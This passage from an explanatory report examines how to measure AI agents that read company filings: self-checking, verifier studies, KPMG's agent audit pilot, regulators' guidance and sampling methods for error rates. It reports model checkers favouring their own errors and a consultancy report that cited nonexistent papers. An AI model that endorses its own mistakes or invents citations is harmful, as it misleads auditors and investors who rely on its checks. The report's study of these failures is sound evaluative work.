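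However, the 600 questions are a very favourable test for the checkers. Hall and colleagues derived both the questions and the answer key from the calculation relations in the filings. The checkers use the same relations, so they come close to recomputing the answer key. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the language-model judges had only an excerpt from the filing.

Guan and colleagues' other tests are more realistic. On 67 questions from FinanceBench, an older set about company filings, their system approved 4 of 22 wrong answers and gave no verdict on 17 of the questions. On the longer analyses, it approved 21 of the 190 wrong answers, while the language model approved 120. The system also rejected 65 of the 167 correct answers and left another 67 answers undecided. The researchers had designed its checks after studying the same 190 errors, so it might do less well on new ones.

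*FormaFin* (2026) applies a similar idea to questions about debt clauses. A small model translates each clause into a formula, and the system flags any answer that differs from the formula's result. The check caught 98.0–99.7% of open models' errors and 95.6% of a frontier model's. One open model answered only 24.1% of the questions correctly, but 99.0% of its answers that passed the check were right. The check worked about equally well for accurate and inaccurate models because the formula did not depend on their answers.

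Checks against filed data also depend on what companies have tagged. If the exact figure a user wants is tagged, a program can look it up and the agent hardly needs to read the filing. The check is weakest for untagged numbers in running text, which are harder to extract.

### When self-checking works

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. For example, confirming that a finished Sudoku is right takes far less time than filling one in. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from using a verifier on Sudoku, logic and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it. Filings involve both kinds of work. The sum of 14 components is easy to check, though a program does it better. Checking whether "net sales and other operating revenue" is the revenue a user wants is about as hard as deciding it in the first place.

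Developers can sometimes replace a hard check with an easier one. Instead of asking a fresh copy whether receivables of 60 are right, they could ask it which date is above the column containing 60. Jin and colleagues tried the equivalent with images by asking a narrow question about a visible detail. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. That trade-off is good when most answers are wrong, but in the example only 30 of the 936 approved figures are. If the same rates applied there, the narrow question would catch about 7 errors and reject about 110 correct figures.

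Repeated runs can also expose unstable answers. If an agent reads Northfold's receivables ten times and gets 70 in six runs and 60 in four, someone should check the filing. Huang and colleagues found that taking the most common of nine answers raised GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems from 76.7% to 88.2%. Debate between copies of the model reached 83.0% with the same number of answers.

Agreement between repeated attempts is much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks in banking, law and consulting ten times each. Where all ten attempts agreed on a point, they were wrong 34% of the time. Where they disagreed, the most common answer was right 47% of the time, but at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases. Agreement makes an answer more likely to be right, but it leaves far too many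 errors for an audit.

The best evidence for self-checking comes from Zhang and colleagues' next step. One copy of the model investigated the points where the attempts differed, and another looked for errors where they agreed. Both could open the source files, recalculate numbers and consult written instructions about common mistakes. A third copy then chose an attempt and corrected it. Across five sets of office tasks, the average score rose by 6.4 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.2 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Majority voting raised it by less than one point with either model.

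This is a real improvement, achieved without a stronger model or an answer key. It is consistent with the 10,000-filing study, where a self-correcting loop that also went back to the source text produced a smaller gain. The method is expensive, though. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 per task for ten attempts, not counting the cost of checking.

Choosing among several attempts helps much more when they disagree. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, it improved Claude's score by 6.1 points where the attempts differed and by only 0.6 where they all gave the same answer. In about 70% of the shared errors that remained after checking, the checker had tested a correct intermediate result and the mistake was in a later step. When the researchers let the system learn from its failures, it wrote itself the sensible rule that a recalculation matching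 the earlier attempts does not count as confirmation.

### The auditor's rule against self-review

The international code of ethics for accountants calls this problem a self-review threat. It arises when accountants rely on an earlier judgment of their own, or of a colleague at the same firm, and may fail to evaluate it properly. In the US, the SEC's independence rules generally prohibit a firm from keeping a company's books and then auditing them, because the firm would be auditing its own work.

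The rule exists partly because people may hide a mistake to protect their reputation or their fees. A fresh copy of a model has neither to protect and doesn't know who produced the figure, but a company that sells an extraction agent and also publishes the approval rate still has those motives.

The risk of missing the same errors is greater when a model checks its own work than when one accountant checks another's. Two accountants at the same firm have different educations and careers, so one may notice what the other missed, whereas two copies of a model have identical weights. The models that Jin and colleagues tested favoured their own errors without being told whose they were, so the effect doesn't require anything like pride.

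The rule allows accountants to check their own work, as any careful accountant does, but forbids them to present that check as an independent audit. A similar distinction makes sense for agents, because a self-check can be good quality control even if it is poor evidence for an outsider.

An AI checker's reliability is easier to measure than a human auditor's. Researchers can run the checker on thousands of figures with known answers and measure how often it misses errors. Nobody can have the same auditor repeat an audit a thousand times, so the profession relies on rules about who may do the work. If a second copy of the extraction model missed very few of the first copy's errors on the filings in question, there would be little reason to reject it as a checker just for being the same model.

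### What self-validation can establish

A self-check can confirm that a date field contains a date and that a column adds up, and repeated runs can show that an answer is unstable. But format and arithmetic errors may be only a small part of the problem. Guan and colleagues sorted the 190 wrong analyses by cause and attributed just two to arithmetic, signs or accounting identities, compared with 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and 32 to a wrong definition, method or interpretation. A language model assigned each cause in a single call and no person checked the results, so the exact split is uncertain, but the imbalance is very large.

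Current agents still make errors of this kind. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on questions about SEC filings. It scored each number separately from the company, concept, period, unit and scope the number was supposed to describe. According to Guan and colleagues, most of the failing answers had an acceptable value but were wrong about what it described. If an agent makes such a misreading consistently, every run will give the same number, the number will appear in the filing, and the arithmetic will be correct.

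Self-validation cannot supply an accuracy rate either, although a measured checker can help to estimate one. Solving the earlier formula for the error rate gives:

error rate = (1 − false rejection rate − approval rate) / (1 − false rejection rate − miss rate)

With an approval rate of 93.6%, a miss rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 4.6%, the estimated error rate is 5%, which matches the true rate. If the false rejection rate were wrongly set at 3%, the estimate would be 9.2%, nearly twice as high. Measuring the miss rate and the false rejection rate requires figures whose correct values come from outside the system, and a random sample of such figures would have given the extractor's accuracy directly.

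## Use by audit firms: the KPMG pilot and the rules on evidence

Audit firms also use agents, and they largely assess the results themselves. In November 2026 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, described a pilot in which more than 100 agents worked through an entire audit of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London. Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said the agents asked "better questions" than the firm's accountants. KPMG does not appear to have published an error rate.

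### What the agents did

Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants built the system in four months, according to *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026). The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. Staff set the agents' objectives, gave them information about the company and its previous audits, and reviewed their work. KPMG ran its normal audit at the same time. It did not use the pilot to sign off the accounts, according to the Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*.

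This is a much broader task than reading a 10-K, and the agents had material that no filing contains. Even a very good result would therefore be weak evidence of how well agents perform when they work from filings alone.

The press reports describe only one specific failure, in which an agent could not match regulations with the company's documents and an auditor stepped in. It would help to know how the auditor found out. If the agent reported that it was stuck, the failure did little harm, but if it gave a confident wrong answer that a person happened to notice, there may have been other wrong answers that nobody noticed.

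The system logs every interaction with a timestamp, so a reviewer can trace how an agent reached a conclusion. The log is less helpful for finding problems that no agent looked for.

Burnet said that the technology could not yet handle thousands of audits and that few companies have clean enough data for it, according to *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026). If KPMG picked a company with unusually tidy records, the agents probably did better than they would on a typical client.

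### What the pilot can show

Burnet said the AI audit was "aligning to" the normal one "in most cases" (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250*). As with Deva's 94%, the meaning depends on what counts as a case. Most checks in an audit find nothing wrong, so a system that never reported a problem would also agree with the accountants in most cases.

The disagreements would be more informative. Suppose KPMG followed up every problem that either team raised and sorted the real errors like this:

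| | Accountants found it | Accountants missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found it | 8 | 2 |
| Agents missed it | 4 | Unknown |

The agents found two errors that the accountants had missed, which would be good evidence that they are useful, but nobody can count the errors that both teams missed. If the two teams' misses were independent, there would be about one such error (4 × 2 / 8). They probably aren't independent, because the agents worked towards KPMG's objectives and used information from its earlier audits. Both teams could easily miss an error that KPMG had overlooked for years, so the true number might be one, but it might also be much higher, such as ten.

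The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, warns about this kind of input in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). In one example, an auditor gives a tool last year's memo, which is partly out of date, and the tool's output then leaves out important considerations.

The claim about better questions is easier to believe, because a question doesn't have to be right to be useful. If an agent asks why a customer's balance has doubled, an accountant can find out, and a question that turns up nothing wastes only some time. The accountants who worked with the agents are well placed to judge this. However, Burnet's department built the system, so she has an interest in its success. KPMG could make the claim much easier to assess by publishing how many of the agents' questions the accountants had not thought of, and how many of those led to a correction.

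KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits. That should give a better idea of the costs and of how often people have to step in, but it may reveal little about missed errors. If 2% of companies' accounts contained a material error, there would be about a two-in-three chance (0.98 to the 20th power) that none of the 20 did, leaving the agents no material errors to miss.

### Testing every transaction

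Burnet also said that AI lets auditors test all of a company's data, where previously they might have tested only a sample.

Suppose a company has 200,000 sales invoices, of which 200 are wrong. A random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no wrong invoices. An agent with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 180 wrong invoices and 1,998 correct ones. About 11 in 12 flags would be false, but accountants who checked a random 100 of the flagged invoices would still find about eight errors. The agent is clearly better than random sampling for finding individual errors.

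The sample is better, though, for drawing conclusions about the invoices that nobody examined, because an auditor checks each of the 100 sampled invoices thoroughly, for example against delivery records and payments. A list of flags doesn't support such conclusions unless the auditor knows how many errors the agent misses. The FRC notes in its guidance that results for a whole population may be less conclusive about each item than traditional tests, and that comparing the two numerically may be impossible. It accepts the newer methods as long as firms don't overstate how persuasive the results are.

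### What the FRC expects of auditors

The FRC published this guidance on 30 March 2026. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), no other audit regulator in the world had issued guidance on generative and agentic AI in audits. It covers three risks:

- The tool's output is wrong or incomplete.
- The output is fine, but the auditor misuses it. For example, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises those parts, and the auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts.
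- The firm's methods fall short of auditing standards even when the tool works and people use it as intended.

UK firms must have quality systems that give reasonable assurance that their audits meet professional standards. Many firms therefore certify that a tool works as intended, based on testing, before auditors rely on it. The FRC suggests testing the tool on ordinary and unusual cases, and for known weaknesses such as overconfidence. If a firm releases a tool to a few teams before full certification, those teams often still carry out the normal procedures in full, as KPMG did in its pilot.

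The FRC sets no minimum accuracy. It leaves the tolerance for errors to the firm's professional judgement and allows a higher risk of wrong output if the overall risk of a bad audit falls. This is reasonable in principle. Suppose a traditional test catches half of all material errors, while an AI tool catches 90% when it works but fails completely on one audit in five. Despite those failures, the AI tool would be better because it would catch 72% of errors overall (0.9 × 0.8). But a firm can make this comparison only if it has measured both methods.

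Under the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), auditors also have to record their use of AI tools on the audit file, though the firm can keep some technical details centrally. Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, told the *Financial Times* that auditors remain accountable for explaining and verifying what the AI produces.

The FRC's 2026 guidance seems too optimistic in suggesting that a model can meaningfully review its own earlier output if the prompt gives it different priorities. Jin and colleagues' results with fresh copies of a model give reason to doubt this. A different prompt may help, but a firm should measure how much before relying on it. The FRC also suggests using different models and adding human review, so a firm that followed all of its advice would not depend on the self-check alone.

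### When nobody checks what the tool passes over

The FRC illustrates its advice with two hypothetical tools that need very different amounts of human checking. The first summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. It can direct the auditor to important passages, but the auditor still has to read the minutes. The FRC's imaginary firm considered a more complex tool that might have made reading them unnecessary, but doubted that current models would be consistent enough.

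The second tool reads a company's sales contracts and looks for signs that revenue might be wrong, such as refunds or payments that depend on later events. It gives each contract a risk score, and the auditor tests those above a threshold. The auditor also deals with cases that the tool refers to a person and considers whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, but nobody reviews the tool's decisions contract by contract.

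This approach has the same weakness as investigating only the companies that the M-Score flags, because the auditor can't tell from the results how many errors the tool missed. The FRC tells auditors to watch for signs that the unselected contracts are riskier than expected. It also treats the tool's performance in earlier tests as a good proxy for its performance in use. That is fair only if those tests used contracts with independently established answers and the client's contracts are similar. It would be sensible to also check some unselected contracts at random, though this could still miss the errors. If six of 440 unselected contracts were wrong, a random sample of 44 would include at least one of the six a little less than half the time.

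### Do firms measure the effect on quality?

In its *Thematic Review* of June 2025, the FRC reported on how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) certify their automated tools. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended before deploying it, but the FRC found that none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. The firms mainly tracked how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing.

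This is a serious gap, because a tool can pass its tests and still make audits worse. Auditors might trust it too much, use it on unsuitable clients or stop doing a check that used to catch errors. The FRC encouraged the firms to develop ways of measuring the effect.

Firms generally recertify a tool when it changes, and one firm also requires recertification at least every three years. For a tool that contains a language model, recertifying after changes matters far more than the three-year limit, because a routine model update could make a useful tool useless, as with the two versions of Claude Sonnet in FinVerBench. The FRC's 2026 guidance lists material changes to a tool's components as a reason to recertify it.

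The review's evidence comes mostly from 2024, when these firms used generative AI only for tools such as chatbots that assisted their staff. They have since started to use more AI, and may have started to measure more too. KPMG launched a platform for AI agents to support its tax, advisory and audit software (KPMG, 2025). EY has introduced agents across its global audit operations, according to *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026) from the ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. PwC has tested AI on full audits in parallel with its normal work.

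The FRC is planning an Audit Tech and AI Sandbox to test real uses of the technology with regulators involved, according to *The risks and rewards of AI*, a summary by the law firm RPC. The sandbox could produce better evidence than a firm's account of its own pilot, particularly if the FRC also publishes the failures.

### The US rules

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. In June 2024 it amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyse electronic information. The changes apply to fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies they first affect the 2026 accounts.

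The amendments apply to software in general, whether or not it contains a language model. If an auditor uses software to pick out items to investigate, the auditor must determine whether those items point to misstatements or to weak controls. An auditor who uses one analysis for two purposes, such as assessing risks and testing a balance, must make sure it achieves both. When a company supplies electronic information that it received from outsiders, such as bank records, the auditor must evaluate whether it is reliable.

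These rules mainly cover how auditors handle the items a tool flags and the data they put into it. Like the FRC, the PCAOB sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate.

### Selling what the agents find

The FRC issued further guidance in November 2026, this time on auditors' independence. Wraight (2026) reports in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* that sharing insights from AI with an audited company can threaten that independence, although the FRC does not ban the use of AI. For example, an audit firm's agents might notice that a client is slow to collect its debts, and the firm might help to design a new procedure. The following year, the firm would be auditing the results of its own advice, which is again a self-review threat.

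The FRC also told firms not to overhype their AI to sell extra services to audit clients, according to *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026). That commercial motive is another reason to want outside figures when a firm says its agents are better than its accountants.

### Errors that reached outsiders

Human review at a large firm can miss even simple errors. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that cited nonexistent academic papers. The report was consultancy work, so it isn't evidence about audit tools. Anyone who looked up the references would have found the problem, but a reviewer could look up a figure from the wrong column of a 10-K and still miss the mistake.

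Companies' own use of AI in preparing financial reports has also caused errors. *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that one in four executives in an August 2026 survey admitted that such errors had reached external audiences. This is a share of executives, not an error rate. If each executive's company published 1,000 AI-produced figures and errors were independent, an error in only one of every 3,500 figures would leave a quarter of the companies with at least one error. But executives can admit only to errors they know about, so the true share of companies affected could be much higher.

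## How to test an agent independently

KPMG has not published how many errors its agents missed or how many of their findings were wrong. An outside tester can measure both with correct answers produced without the agent and a random sample that includes filings the agent did not flag.

### Where the right answers come from

| Source | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' XBRL tags | Extraction from thousands of filings | The companies' own mistakes become "right" answers |
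| Two people who code each figure separately, with a third to settle disputes | Extraction and consistency in a few hundred filings | Nobody notices a mistake that both people make |
| Planted errors | Consistency checks | The errors may not resemble real ones |

XBRL tags are free, and their totals mostly add up. *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) checked 104,408 tagged totals in the annual reports of 200 randomly chosen companies and found that 87.7% equalled the sum of their components exactly. The share was 98.7% among totals whose components all had a number, so missing components explain most of the mismatches. Neither figure measures the error rate of individual tags, because a single wrong component makes the whole total fail the check, and swapping two tags can leave the sum unchanged.

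The record looks worse when counted per filing. *Quarterly XBRL-based Public Company Financial Report Quality Measurement (March 2019)* (2019), a blog post, reports that 89.1% of 5,716 filings passed a full set of basic accounting checks. It lists 5,063 passes and 623 failures, which don't add up to 5,716. The 5,063 is probably a typo for 5,093, which would fit both the total and the percentage. Older filings are more likely to contain errors. XBRL US (2016) reported that errors covered by its Data Quality Committee's first rules fell by 64% between early 2015 and early 2016.

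Errors in filers' XBRL tags are a problem when the tags serve as the answer key, because agents can make similar errors. *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*, by the law firm Cooley, lists wrong scales, wrong dates and wrong period types. If the key contains such a mistake, the test rewards an agent for repeating it and penalizes one that reads the page correctly, as with Daloopa's database in FinRetrieval. *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* (2026) warns that evaluation on such noisy labels can mislead. A key built from standard tags also leaves out items for which companies created their own tags, and these items are probably harder than average.

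Applying fixed rules to the tags creates a different problem, because a system can score well by reproducing the rules. A high score in the FinReason Cup, a contest whose practice cases come from FinAuditing's recomputation task, mainly shows that a system can do this. In *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, Beskorovainyi (2026) describes his entry, a program with no language model that reproduced three of the Data Quality Committee's rules. It scored 95.3% on the final 680 cases, while the best entries scored 97.8%. In 117 of the 332 practice cases, the "correct" value is the reported number with its sign reversed. In 132 of them, the text given to contestants did not contain the requested figure, so no system could have read more than about 60% of the answers from it.

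Some researchers use commercial databases instead, but vendors adjust figures to make companies comparable. Martin's method of tracing each line of a statement across years matched a vendor's series on 96% of the values they shared, and either could be responsible for the mismatches. Mismatches on 4% of values can distort a test. Markelevich (2025) describes a study in which he and his colleagues had a language model find 26 items in 5,000 annual reports, apparently with commercial databases as the answer key. Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* reports error rates of 18.2% with plain text, 15.8% with HTML and 9.2% with XBRL. Some of the errors in that 9.2% may be figures that the model read correctly and the vendor had changed.

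For smaller tests, two people can record each figure without seeing the agent's answer or each other's, and a third can settle any differences. There seem to be no published error rates for this procedure on 10-Ks. The nearest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who used a program to extract answers for the NumTrace answer key and had a financial analyst check 853 of them. The analyst found errors in 33 (3.9%), but the value itself was wrong in only 0.8% of the answers checked. The researchers then corrected the key.

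An uncorrected key of that quality would make a good agent look much worse than it is. If an agent gets 97% of figures right and its errors are unrelated to the key's, it will match the key on only about 93% (0.97 × 0.961). Its measured error rate would be about 7%, more than twice the true rate of 3%.

Double coding catches most slips, but not shared misreadings. Suppose each coder gets 30 of 1,000 figures wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about one figure. But if confusing tables lead the second coder to repeat ten of the first coder's mistakes, those ten errors will enter the answer key, because the third coder sees only the 40 figures on which the first two disagree.

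A tester who plants errors knows exactly what changed, but some of the errors may be impossible to find. Panda found that 119 of the 1,942 planted errors (6%) in the full FinVerBench collection were in lines that the statements did not show. Visible errors can be too easy to spot if they leave stray decimals. A better test would copy filers' real mistakes, such as a reversed sign, a wrong scale or last year's number in this year's column. Someone also has to check the original statements for errors that were already there.

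### A worked test

Suppose an agent reviews 10,000 filings and flags 200 as containing an error. Experts read all 200 and confirm 120. They also read 500 of the 9,800 unflagged filings, chosen at random, and find errors in five, or 1%, which implies that about 98 of the 9,800 contain errors.

| | Contains an error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 98 (estimate) | 9,702 (estimate) | 9,800 |
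| Total | 218 | 9,782 | 10,000 |

Of the agent's 200 flags, 120 are correct, so its precision is 60%. It should have flagged 218 items, so its recall is 120 of 218, or about 55%. Its accuracy is 98.2%, barely above the 97.8% that a program would get by never flagging anything.

The recall figure depends on just five filings, so it needs an interval. The general form of the Wilson interval, for a share p found in a sample of n, is:

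(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If 5 of 500 sampled unflagged filings (1%) contain an error, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all unflagged filings that contain one is 0.43% to 2.32%.

| Share of unflagged filings with an error | Errors missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | 42 | 74% |
| 1% | 98 | 55% |
| 2.32% | 227 | 35% |

The agent might therefore find anywhere from a third to three-quarters of the errors. If the experts read 2,000 unflagged filings and found 20 errors, the interval would narrow to 44–65%.

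Recall can't be estimated without the sample of unflagged filings. M-Score screening has the same problem when investigators check only the flagged companies. The sample also has to be random. If the experts had read 500 filings by famous companies, or the 500 the agent was least confident about, the 1% would apply only to filings of that kind.

Experts can still concentrate on difficult filings, such as those of large and complex companies, where Markelevich and his colleagues found more mistakes. To do so, they can divide the filings into complex and simple groups, choose at random within each, and weight the results. Suppose the unflagged filings include 1,800 complex ones and 8,000 simple ones, and the experts read 300 of the complex filings and 200 of the simple ones. Each error they find in a complex filing stands for six (1,800 / 300), and each error in a simple one stands for 40 (8,000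 / 200). Six errors in the complex group and one in the simple group would imply 76 missed errors (36 + 40). More than half of that estimate would come from a single simple filing, so the experts shouldn't read too few of them.

The experts' own mistakes also matter, particularly among the unflagged filings, where errors are rare. If they overlook one error in five, the agent missed about 123 errors instead of 98, and its recall is 49%. If they wrongly see an error in only 0.5% of correct filings, two or three of the five errors they found aren't real, and recall is about 71%. Mixing flagged and unflagged filings and hiding which is which helps ensure that the experts search both equally hard.

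### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a tester checks 300 randomly chosen figures and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99 to the 300th power is 0.049. At any higher rate it would happen less often. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation for this limit is 3/n. (The Wilson formula gives 1.3%, because it also allows for error in the other direction.)

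The result does not show that the error rate is zero. At an error rate of 1%, a database with 25 figures from each of 10,000 filings would contain 2,500 wrong figures. To support an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate, a tester would need to check about 3,000 figures and find no errors.

Even the 1% limit assumes that the 300 figures are independent. If they come from only 12 filings, with 25 figures each, they contain less information, because errors tend to cluster within filings. A standard correction is:

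effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of figures per filing. The correlation ρ is 0 if errors in the same filing are unrelated, and 1 if each filing's figures are either all right or all wrong.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Upper limit for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.04 | 153 | 1.9% |
| 0.2 | 52 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

If every filing had all 25 fields, the clustering in the 10,000-filing study would correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.15 to 0.2. A tester who finds no errors can't estimate ρ from the sample. Checking one figure from each of 300 filings avoids the need to estimate it.

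### Figures the model already knows

A model that saw Apple's revenue many times in training may give the right figure without reading the filing. This is a form of contamination, in which a test's answers are in the training data. The agent's score then overstates how well it would read an unfamiliar filing.

Models remember a lot of financial data. In *Profit Mirage* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 averaged 85.4% on questions about past market prices, such as Nvidia's closing price on a particular date. Many websites repeat share prices, so models probably remember them better than a figure in the notes of a small company's 10-K. Panda reports that Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models' predictions fell to the level of chance when the researchers altered companies' financial statements. The models may have been relying on memory, although the changes may also have removed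 useful information.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work reliably. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites evidence that instructions to disregard facts after a certain date work only partly. In the paper's own test, models estimate economic figures before the figures are officially released.

The test should use filings published after the model's training data ended. Even these contain old figures that the model may already know, because, as Martin notes, a 10-K shows two balance sheets and three years of income and cash flows. The questions should therefore cover only the newest period. The tester also has to block web search, or the agent may find the figure in a press release. Each new model has later training data, so the test will eventually need new filings.

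Altering the figures lets a tester reuse old filings. Multiplying every dollar amount in Northfold's filing by 1.1 keeps the totals consistent, whereas changing only revenue would break them. Revenue becomes 550, cost of sales 330 and gross profit 220, and profit margins don't change. If an agent gives revenue as 500, the number did not come from the altered filing. Disguising the company's name also helps. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) uses renamed entities to study how far models rely on prior knowledge when they correct errors in databases. If an agent scores 96% on the original filings and 91% on the altered ones, as much as five points may come from memory.

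### Comparing agents with people

An agent that gets 5% of figures wrong could still be better than the people who now do the work, but measured human error rates are scarce. In the test of planted errors in prospectuses and contracts, human reviewers found only 44–61% of the errors. Panda cites an estimate of 92% accuracy for human experts on a set of financial mathematics problems, on which the best system scored 60.9%. But that is a different task from auditing filings, and AI has improved a great deal since.

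Inspectors also find deficiencies in human audits. Digital Financial Reporting's *Financial Statement and Audit Quality* (2025), a blog post that cites the PCAOB, reports deficiencies in 26% of the inspected 2024 audits by six large networks of firms. The post dates its source to April 2024, which is too early for a full year's results, so one of the dates may be wrong. It also reports that companies restated their accounts for material errors at a rate of about 3% a year between 2005 and 2024. This rate includes only errors that were discovered.

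A deficiency usually means that the auditor gathered too little evidence for an opinion that may still have been correct. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky. The 26% therefore does not mean that a quarter of audited accounts were wrong.

Agent accuracy is also measured per figure, while deficiency rates are measured per audit. If an audit has 300 procedures and auditors perform each one properly 99.9% of the time, about 26% of audits will have at least one deficiency (1 − 0.999 to the 300th power) and 74% will have none. An agent that reads 90% of figures correctly isn't necessarily better than these auditors.

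A fair comparison would give people and the agent the same filings, questions and tolerance for error. A different group would have to write the answer key, because people tested against their own key will always agree with it. The comparison should also record time and cost, since an agent that matches a person's accuracy at a tenth of the price is still useful.

### What an accuracy claim should state

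The worked test could support a claim like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag filings with an error in the three main financial statements |
| Unit counted | One filing |
| Tolerance | Any difference that rounding can't explain |
| Sample | 10,000 10-Ks and 10-Qs filed from May to October 2026; experts read all 200 flagged filings and a random 500 of the others |
| Prevalence | About 2.2%, estimated from the sample |
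| Who set the answers | Two accountants working separately and a third for disputes, none of whom saw the agent's output |
| System and date | Exact model version, prompt, agent framework and tools, tested in November 2026 |
| Result | Precision 60%, recall 55% (95% interval 35–74%) |

The experts checked all 200 flags, so the 60% is exact for this set if their judgments were right. As a forecast for similar filings, it has an interval of about 53–67%.

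Anyone reporting extraction accuracy also has to explain how they treat missing answers. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) counts a number as accurate only if the model answers in a valid format, with the right unit and a value within the tolerance. When models received HTML that preserved the tables, they declined to answer 3.4% of questions, compared with 22.5% under a simpler text search. However, more of the answers they attempted contained wrong values or calculations. An accuracy figure that left out unanswered questions would hide this trade-off.

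### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt and agent framework. Upgrading the model can make a system worse. Markelevich told Lugo that a newer version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML filings. The two versions of Claude Sonnet in FinVerBench are a more extreme example. Changing the framework can also affect results, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Herculean. A new prompt that asks for "anything unusual" could raise recall but also give reviewers far more false positives.

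A new measurement is also needed when the scoring software changes. Zhu and colleagues fixed 18 kinds of fault in their scorer, such as treating a refusal as a missing answer. The share of Claude's figures that passed their check of company, concept, period, unit and scope rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers hadn't changed.

Developers who keep adjusting an agent to the same test will fit it to that test's quirks. Beskorovainyi chose two features of his program because they improved its score on the contest's public leaderboard. Its official score then fell from 96.3% on the leaderboard to 95.3% on the final cases. He points out that the drop could be chance, but overfitting would also produce a drop. An independent tester should keep some filings secret and use them only for the final measurement.

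A retest can take fairly little work if the old and new versions process the same figures, because the tester can concentrate on the ones where their answers differ. Suppose the new version corrects 30 of the old version's errors in 1,000 figures but makes 18 new ones. The net gain of 12 could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 7 (the square root of 30 + 18). The 18 new errors are still worth examining, because if most involve the same mistake, such as taking nine-month figures for three-month ones, the developer can fix it before anyone relies on the new version.
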